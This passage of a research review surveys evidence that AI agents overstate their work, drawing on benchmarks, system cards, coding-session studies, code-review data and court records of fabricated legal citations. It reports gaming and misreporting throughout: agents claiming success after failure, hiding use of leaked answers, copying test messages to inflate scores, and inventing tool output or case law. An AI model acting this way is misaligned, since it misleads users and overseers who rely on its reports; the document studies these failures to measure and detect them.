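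In Anthropic's test, the user asks about the state of work that is already over, whereas in OverclaimBench the agent decides when to stop and then has to account for that decision. Anthropic's transcripts are also shorter than those with similar failures in production. In the card, Anthropic calls this group of tests "toy" evaluations that are less predictive of long tasks, where it considers such failures most likely, but it expects the ranking of models to carry over.

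The test may exaggerate the improvement because Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model that originally did the work had misled the user. Models that resemble the original one are likely to fail on the same cases, while a newer model may fail on cases the test doesn't include. The card gives a similar warning about another test, which Anthropic built from the failures of Opus 4.6.

Other tests in the card show that the same model's honesty varies with the situation. In one test, Claude models could come across leaked answers while solving a problem. When told that using leaked information was cheating, all the models became less likely to mention that they had used it. When explicitly asked to report leaks, Mythos 5 still failed to do so in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen one.

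In another test, Anthropic asked models to analyse data with existing code that contained flaws. Mythos 5 noticed the flaws every time but tended to present them as deliberate choices. One script counted people with no recorded age as 0 years old. Opus 4.8 fixed this and explained the change. Mythos 5 mentioned that the zeros lowered the average, but it kept the rule and called it a "convention", so a reader in a hurry could easily miss the error.

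The *Claude Fable 5* card also describes a case similar to those in OverclaimBench. A user asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively. The model made one tool call, said there were no relevant papers and stopped, with 2.43 million tokens of its budget left.

Information about newer models is less specific. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it completed a task. It also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to say something false when it considers the harm small. The summary gives no rates for either behavior.

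OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That category is much broader than false reports, so the result doesn't show how much the reports improved. Outsiders also have trouble checking such results. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the card barely explains OpenAI's internal hallucination test and doesn't even give the number of questions.

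### Claims of success after failure

OverclaimBench checks an agent's report against its actions. Another kind of test checks the report against the result, for example by looking in the database for a refund the agent announced. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise.

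Advani examined 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families serve simulated customers. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and 616 of these ended with a false claim of success (36% of failures and 6% of all runs). The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% to 79% across models and was highest for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length.

Advani classified the failures by searching the agents' final messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "all set". Human labels agreed with this method in 91.5% of 200 cases. But the search doesn't distinguish a false statement from a true one about the wrong action. If an agent cancels a flight it should have rebooked and truthfully says so, the run can count as a false success. The agent's message wouldn't be an overclaim, because the transcript would contain the cancellation.

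False success accounted for 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. An agent may be less likely to claim success when the other party can see that the device still doesn't work. But the telecom tasks also differ in other ways, and Advani wants more settings of this kind before drawing a causal conclusion.

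On AppWorld, a second benchmark, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so this part of the study didn't depend on interpreting their wording. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, the agent had recorded "success" in 75.8%. The models were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

AI judges were poor at detecting false success. Advani scored them on the same scale that Steyvers and colleagues used for people, where 0.5 is chance. On tau2-bench, none of the five judges scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts tested, even when given the full task specification. Confident closing phrases made the judges more likely to believe that the agent had finished, whether or not it had. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It had the advantage of learning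 from labelled examples, and it might stop working if agents changed how they write.

An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way, for example by skipping a required policy check. Advani cites Cao and colleagues (2026), who found such violations in 27–78% of the runs that an earlier version of the benchmark counted as successes. Checking the transcript can catch violations that a check of the final state misses.

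### Tasks that can't succeed

Researchers can also make a task impossible, so that any claim of success is false. According to Smyth and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (2026) broke tools, removed files or supplied decoy sources, and found that agents hid the obstacle and reported success. Such tests leave little doubt about whether the agent succeeded, but agents in ordinary use may rarely meet sabotaged tasks.

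In a simple test of this kind, described in the Fable 5 card, Anthropic asked models to run code, read a file or query a database without giving them a tool to do so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing results in 87% of 500 prompts, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. In the other 13%, it made up output and implied that it had run something. The card links this to a general tendency to attempt an answer, which also helped Mythos 5 answer more factual questions correctly.

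Developers can also use impossible tasks for training. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models came after this change and still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible evidently doesn't teach it to admit that it stopped early on a possible one.

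Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations for the behaviour, neither of which they tested. A grader may score a report that claims completeness higher than one that discloses a gap, so models lose reward for being honest. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then not have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs.

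### Real numbers in the wrong place

A list of the files an agent opened isn't enough to check many of the claims in a research paper. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied whether the numbers in AI-written papers come from the experiments they supposedly describe. They used the results of *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers. An AI judge found that 21 of the 135 resulting papers met its standards of research integrity.

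The judge rarely found overt cheating. Only 1% of its checks for hard-coded results failed, compared with 52% of its checks on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of its checks on whether numbers were traceable. In a typical case, a paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

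| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| In the agent's files, but as a different result | 47 |
| Not found in the available files | 6 |

The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. In the second, held-out set of papers, about three in ten reported results were unsupported.

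They conclude that agents mostly attach real numbers to the wrong experiment instead of inventing them. This fits some examples well, such as a paper that credited its new method with the baseline's score and others that reported a single run's result as an average. But another paper gave an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, and the only match in the logs was a step that took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence.

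Coincidental matches seriously weaken the 81% estimate. To test their method, Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agents' files. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and could be labeled "different result". Even if agents had invented all the unsupported numbers, the split might look much like the one observed. The examples show that misattribution happens, but the split doesn't reliably show how much more common it is than invention. A number's absence from the files doesn't prove invention either, because an agent may have calculated it without saving it.

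The same coincidences make it useless to search the files for a reported value and accept any match. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own checker also compares the words around the number with the label of the matching result. For example, it accepted a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 because a results file contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". To guard against chance matches, it repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered values and requires the original to score higher than all of them.

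| Method | Traceable results accepted (of 158) | Unsupported results accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Any matching value | 158 | 50 |
| Checker | 78 | 7 |
| AI verifier (Claude Opus 5.5) | about 150 | 19 |

The checker's approval is fairly strong evidence that a number has the right source. Most of the numbers it didn't approve were also traceable, so a lack of approval means little. The AI verifier found far more of the traceable numbers but accepted almost three times as many unsupported ones. On the results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues hadn't used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable. Neither method tests whether the experiment was sound.

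This study also provides some of the few comparable figures on newer models. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, failed it on every paper. The judge was GPT-6 Astra itself, so these results call for caution, although a second judge, Opus 5.5, also rated OpenAI's agents highest in a sample of 30 papers. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of those papers and GPT-6 Astra passed six, so the pass rates depend heavily on the judge.

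The checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers and 63% in Sol's, but only 14% in those by Opus 5.5, even though the official judge had rated Opus 5.5 almost as highly as Sol. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge checked a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly, while many of its other numbers were harder to trace. They haven't confirmed this with labelled samples, and they ran the checker on only four of Astra's papers.

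### Scoring the same work twice

These tests all compare something an agent can make look good with something harder to fake. A paired test does this explicitly by giving the same work two scores. One is the score a user would normally look at, which an agent can raise without doing the job properly. The other measures the intended result in a way the agent can't easily influence. The test's result is the difference between the two scores.

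Suppose an agent has to improve a spam filter and can see the messages used to test it. After its changes, accuracy on those messages rises from 75% to 95%, but accuracy on new messages rises only from 75% to 78%. The visible test overstates the improvement by 17 points. This gap doesn't prove gaming, because even honest work tends to do better on the examples used to develop it, and the new messages may be harder. A fair test would first measure the gap when someone does the job honestly.

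In a small pilot, four models each did this spam-filter task 20 times. The filter was a written prompt with example messages, and the user asked for about ten new and more varied examples. A model could raise the visible score by copying test messages into the prompt. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did this, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did it in 11 runs and Qwen3-coder in 15. Gemini disclosed the copying in two of its 11 runs, and Qwen never disclosed it. When the user objected and asked for new examples, Gemini kept copied messages in one run and Qwen in four.

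The user made the same accusation in every run, even when the model had copied nothing. GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 didn't dispute it when it was false. A model's agreement that it did something wrong is therefore weak evidence that it did. This also matters for reports, like Greenblatt's, of models that admit to unfinished work when asked.

The pilot shows that some models game an ordinary-looking task, but little else. It covers mostly older models and only one task, chosen because an AI assistant had already behaved this way on a similar one. A model that copies test messages 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not copying them in any of the 20 runs. Most importantly, the pilot only counted copied messages. It didn't run the improved filters on the visible messages and on new ones, so it didn't measure the gap between those results, which the method is supposed to reveal.

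## Observation of everyday use: chats, coding sessions and code review

In the trials and benchmarks above, researchers chose the tasks and usually knew the right answers. Researchers who study records of ordinary work don't have either advantage, but the records come from people who had their own reasons to care about the result. The records also cover situations that no trial has set up, such as reviewers' workload doubling within about a year.

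### Chats that produce a document or program

Anthropic (2026) studied 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude for the AI Fluency Index, which tracks how skilfully people work with AI. The conversations each had several exchanges and came from one week of January 2026 (a footnote says January 2025, presumably by mistake). An AI classifier recorded whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact.

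In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced code, a document, an interactive tool or a similar output. Users gave more direction in these conversations than in the others. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. With samples of this size, these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

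Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished. They may want such work mostly when looks or function matter more than accuracy, such as when designing a screen layout. Or they may check the work outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

The index can't distinguish between these explanations because the classifier had access only to the conversation. Someone who runs a program, watches it crash and pastes in the error message has tested it, but the classifier might record only a request for a change. Users were 9.7 points more likely to refine their work when Claude produced such an output, which rules out the explanation that they simply take the first version and leave. In the sample as a whole, people who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't, so we would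 have expected more questioning here.

Atlassian's randomised trial is better evidence than the index that polish itself reduces criticism. The index suggests that people also voice fewer doubts about finished-looking work when the task is their own, although the difference is small and may have a harmless cause.

### False claims in work reports

People who delegate work to a coding agent often read its report instead of the code. Yang and colleagues, who described the agent that failed to create the database tables, measured how often such reports are wrong. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share, and took one report from each session where they could. They checked 435 of these reports against the agent's earlier actions and tool results.

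Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. They don't offer the percentage as an estimate for the whole collection. They left claims unresolved where the records were incomplete, for instance, so the true share in their sample could be higher.

The figure also mixes serious and trivial faults. One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button, an error a user would notice at once and might not mind. The figure also isn't comparable with the rates from OverclaimBench, which concern only unread files in long reviews.

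To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the error. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, some in more than one. One example in the table involves a pull request, a proposed change to a project that others can review before someone merges it.

| Category | Claims | What an agent reported | What the records showed |
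|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | A rebuilt plugin would start normally | The agent had tested it only with a stand-in for the real services, and it hung on the user's next try |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A code check was "all clean" | The agent had kept only a line confirming that the check ran, and a later check found an error |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A particular audio component caused the silence | The agent hadn't ruled out the other components |
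| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix was already in a pull request | The merge had happened over an hour before the agent wrote the fix |

Agents that overstated their success had usually done some of the work. In 110 claims, part of the job was missing. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. The tests were real and would have reassured any reviewer who didn't check where the changes had gone.

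In another 71 claims, the work failed under a condition the agent had promised to cover. For example, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default. In 56 claims, the agent treated a real intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked, as with the missing tables.

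The 69.3% figure probably overstates this category's share of errors. The set includes only errors that users noticed, and a feature that doesn't work is easy to notice. Users may not notice a wrong explanation of why something broke as long as the fix works.

Sorting out a challenged report took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded model and tool time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, so a minority of long cases raised the averages. In the slowest tenth of cases, recorded time exceeded 32 minutes.

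These times leave out what people spent on reading, testing and thinking between messages, but they include work the agent would have had to do even if it had reported accurately. For example, the agent that uploaded its changes to the wrong place still had to upload them to the right one. The figures therefore combine the time spent correcting the report with the time spent correcting the work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, but some of that difference may come from the broken software itself, which annoys people even when an agent is honest about it.

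### What developers complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, covered many more sessions with a coarser method. They searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. An AI model extracted the episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half as poorly supported. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

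In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. The only more common complaints were that the agent had broken an explicit instruction (38.33%) and that it had misread what the developer wanted (26.95%).

These are shares of complaints, not of sessions. There were about 3,600 episodes of false reporting, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in twice that share of reports, even though they examined only one report per session. Some of the difference comes from their broader definition, which includes unsupported claims that few users would bother to dispute, and some is probably due to users not noticing false claims.

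Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% needed pushback from the developer, and the agent fixed the problem on its own in only 2.99%. But Tang and colleagues found their episodes by looking for objections, so they would have missed most mistakes that agents corrected before anyone objected. The damage was usually minor. In 90.5% of all episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and just 11 episodes caused harm that was hard to reverse.

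Tang and colleagues also report that false reports made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of complaints fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. For example, if complaints fell from 10 to 5 per hundred user messages while the share about false reports rose from 20% to 25%, complaints about false reports would fall from 2 to 1.25 per hundred messages.

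The growth is also no longer statistically significant when Tang and colleagues separate code editor sessions from command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs. False reports account for 26.66% of complaints on the command line and 20.36% in editors. Command-line sessions became more common over the period, so this shift may explain part of the growth.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) bases many of its benchmark tasks on interviews with programmers about work they had just done. An AI model played the user, so the benchmark isn't a record of everyday use. An AI judge reviewed each full transcript. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed the automatic checks in 23 of 32 runs, but the judge rated the result fit for purpose in only 11. Seven reviews criticised unreliable checking or reporting, including final reports that claimed that tests had passed when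 the transcript recorded failures.

The judge may have been too strict, since Podivilov and colleagues haven't yet formally compared it with human reviewers. The false claims about tests are a firmer finding than the overall scores, because anyone can look up the failed checks in the transcript.

### An expert's account of hard-to-check work

Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research covers work that ordinary coding records mostly leave out, such as large research projects where no set of tests can settle whether the result is good. The essay is a personal account rather than a measurement, but he inspected the work closely and repeatedly questioned the agents about it.

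In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could switch tasks while waiting, and to let users interrupt it at certain points. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added none of the interruption points and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Greenblatt had to ask directly before it admitted that it hadn't done the conversion.

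In another case, several agents worked in parallel to improve a score, and one of them cheated. Greenblatt had another agent merge their approaches and describe the differences. A careful reader could have spotted the cheating from that agent's summary, but the agent didn't draw attention to it. Greenblatt spent time tuning the combined version before he found out.

He also tried to stop agents from finishing early. An agent could end its work only by writing a set sentence saying that it had completed the task and gone through the whole checklist. Sometimes an agent wrote the sentence when this was not true.

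Greenblatt attributes these cases to apparent-success-seeking, which he thinks comes mainly from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader can't tell that an agent skipped the hardest part, the agent may score better by leaving it out than by trying and visibly failing. An agent trained this way would learn to skip the parts it might get wrong without saying so. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues showed a similar effect on a smaller scale.

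This explanation is an inference from how the agents behaved, not from records of their training. A narrower habit could also explain some of the behaviour. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Greenblatt suggests it may have learned to avoid reaching that limit.

He warns that his use of AI is unusual because he sets very difficult tasks and often lets agents run unsupervised for a long time. He expects people who work closely with an agent on typical programming tasks to encounter these problems much less. He also concedes that he can't always tell whether an agent didn't try or couldn't do better. His account is therefore useful for showing how the failures happen, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

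In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70% that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% that they would virtually disappear. Both forecasts assume tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the answer. The forecasts run until April 2027, but misleading reports were still common in OverclaimBench in September 2026.

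Some replies to the Redwood Research essay describe similar experiences, and others raise objections. One user wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test, called it a "pre-existing failure", and almost never checked whether that was true. Another reported that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the essay, was better at completing the whole task.

An employee of an AI company accepted Greenblatt's description but found the behaviour less frightening than the strategic deception many researchers had expected from models this capable. In the employee's view, the models follow simple habits and generally admit mistakes when asked.

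Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that an AI can also fail at a hard problem while trying its best. Dai suggested that this could be the more serious danger because it is harder to notice. A reviewer can expose overselling by asking the agent whether it really finished the job, but this won't reveal an error the agent doesn't recognise.

### More code for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

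AI use explains only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output 1.46-fold, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose how much to use it. Developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

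More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't increase.

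Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so neither replaces the other well. With equal weights for simplicity, the standard economic formula for output at this elasticity is Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is AI effort, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

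Review is one of the steps that depend on people. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about 50%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

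Since there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, these shares imply that the number with a human comment rose by about two thirds and the number no person had reviewed rose about ninefold.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in the public projects of 224 organisations and prominent developers in AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for the rest. The decline in comments on the rest suggests that heavier workloads affect the review of all code, although some of those pull requests probably involved AI use that left no trace.

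*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a different trend in another sample of public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged pull requests by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. Both trends could be real, because the company started with nearly universal human review and then struggled to keep up, while many public projects had at first merged agents' work without human review.

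The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agent-written code is independently reviewed more often than human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if they count as the author.

Agarwal and colleagues then used AI to analyse a sample of 3,100 blog posts and forum threads in which developers discuss code review. Many developers describe skimming when they have too much to read, and approving changes out of fatigue after hours of reviewing. Some write that clean, conventional-looking AI code makes them less suspicious, while others have become more suspicious and read every line, which takes longer. Reviewers also complain that nobody can explain why the code is written the way it is, because no person designed it.

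These posts are opinions, mostly from vocal early adopters, and AI may have written some of them. Still, they suggest how heavy review workloads and polished code could reinforce each other. A reviewer who has time for only a quick check has little to judge by except how the code looks.

Overload may also lead teams to adopt AI reviewers, according to interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). In the accompanying survey, 79% of developers said they used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 89% said they checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid. Developers may overstate how carefully they check, and checking the AI's comments doesn't reveal flaws it failed to mention.

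### Do reverted changes measure hidden flaws?

He and colleagues found no clear drop in quality at the company. The share of pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed about the same, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes. This is good evidence against widespread obvious failures, because if AI had introduced many errors that broke the product immediately, developers would have had to revert a larger share of the changes.

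But a flaw leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The share of reviewed changes that developers revert because of a flaw is therefore roughly f × a × n × u:

- f is the share of changes with a flaw.
- a is the false acceptance rate.
- n is the chance that someone notices the flaw and traces it to the change during the study.
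- u is the chance that they then undo the change.

Suppose 10% of changes have a flaw, reviewers accept half of those, someone traces 40% of the accepted flaws to the changes that caused them, and developers revert half of those changes. The revert rate is then 1% of all changes. If reviewers instead accept 70% of flawed changes and someone traces only 29% of the accepted flaws, the revert rate is still about 1%, but reviewers now accept 7 flawed changes in every 100, up from 5.

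These numbers are invented, but developers might trace fewer flaws for two reasons. AI-written pull requests reached about 90% of the total only near the end of the study, so much of that code had little time to fail. Developers may also take longer to find the cause of a problem in code that nobody on the team wrote or read closely. A flat revert rate could instead mean that the AI-written code had fewer flaws or that AI reviewers caught what people missed.

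A second clue is that bug fixes seem to have grown faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They had no records linking fixes to the original defects, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. After their AI-written changes, developers didn't submit fixes more often than new features, which is some evidence that the extra fixes weren't repairing AI-written code. The categories also depend partly on pull request titles, which AI tools write in a more uniform style than people do.

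A direct estimate would require experts to take a random sample of merged changes, some reviewed by humans and some not, and spend enough time searching them for flaws. Even then, a higher flaw rate among the unreviewed changes wouldn't prove that skipping review caused it, because teams choose which changes to leave unreviewed.

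## Court records: fabricated citations in legal filings

Lawyers have a reason to check their opponents' citations, because showing that the other side relied on a nonexistent case will usually win the point. Flaws in code can stay hidden because nobody has a similar reason to look for them. Citations are also fairly easy to check, since most court decisions are public and a citation gives the volume and page where the decision should be. Judges who discover an invented case often record who drafted the filing, who signed it and what each person checked, sometimes based on sworn testimony. Few other settings produce such detailed accounts of how bad AI work got past its reviewers.

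### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of "super search engine".

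According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz then told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline, asked it for supporting cases, and then asked for more. ChatGPT made them up. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors. He hadn't looked up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

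Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find most of the cited cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and hadn't found it. He testified that he thought ChatGPT must have found it somewhere he couldn't, perhaps because it was unpublished. Neither lawyer withdrew the brief.

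Castel couldn't find the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. He then signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, attaching what looked like copies or excerpts of all but one of the decisions. ChatGPT had invented six of the attached decisions.

The fake opinions had docket numbers, the names of real judges and detailed facts, but their content didn't make sense. *Varghese* began as a claim over one man's death and became another man's claim that an airline had denied him boarding on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another fake opinion confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cited itself as precedent. Reading the first pages of *Varghese* or looking up its citation, which belonged to a different case, would have been enough to raise suspicion.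 Schwartz did ask ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that it was.

The lawyers admitted in late May that the cases were fake. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He faulted LoDuca for signing the original brief without reading any of the cited cases, but he put most weight on what the lawyers did after Avianca's challenge. He wrote that the record "now would look quite different" if they had come clean then.

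Even without the fake cases, the brief would have been poorly supported. Castel found that only one of the real cases it cited fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other did in part. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their own brief, but soon corrected the error.

### Counting the cases

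Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI-hallucinated material in April 2025. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and find or imply that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, although he makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI.

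He sorts the errors into several categories. "Fabricated" covers cases, laws or exhibits that don't exist. "False quotes" are quoted words that don't appear in the source. "Misrepresented" sources are real but don't support the claim. He also marks overturned cases cited as good law. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases, so it presumably includes some of the nonexistent cases cited inside the fake opinions.

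The database held 116 cases in late May 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), and 712 by the end of that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November. For the United States alone, Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, gives 11 cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to 27 July.

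The number of new cases per quarter may have started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

The decline is less certain than it looks, because Charlotin often finds decisions long after judges issue them. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 cases for 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases in late December 2025, so he must have added about 230 older ones since then, an increase of roughly a third. The same increase would raise the third quarter of 2026 from 376 to about 500, more than the first quarter's current count. Late additions may be smaller now that the database is better known. The fourth quarter was also only a little over half finished. A real decline is plausible, but it will take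 some months to confirm.

Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries on 28 October, up from 76 eight weeks earlier. It includes suspected and disputed incidents, so the total isn't a count of proven AI errors. Employment tribunals account for 24% of the entries and the High Court for 17%.

According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Not all of them involved citations. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible, to get the highest sentence.

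### Who files them

Most of the recorded cases involve people representing themselves. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 US cases in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. In the UK, Lee classifies 64% of entries as involving people representing themselves, including lawyers who do so, and 18% as involving other lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear.

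In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that most of the 129 firms and public offices involved were small. Half (50.4%) were lawyers practising alone, and another 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

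These figures don't show that small firms make more mistakes per filing. Small practices make up much of the US legal profession, and Pfefferkorn didn't compare their share of these cases with their share of all court filings. A large firm may also have staff who catch a fake citation before filing, so no judge writes about the AI's error. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, which would make checking harder for solo lawyers.

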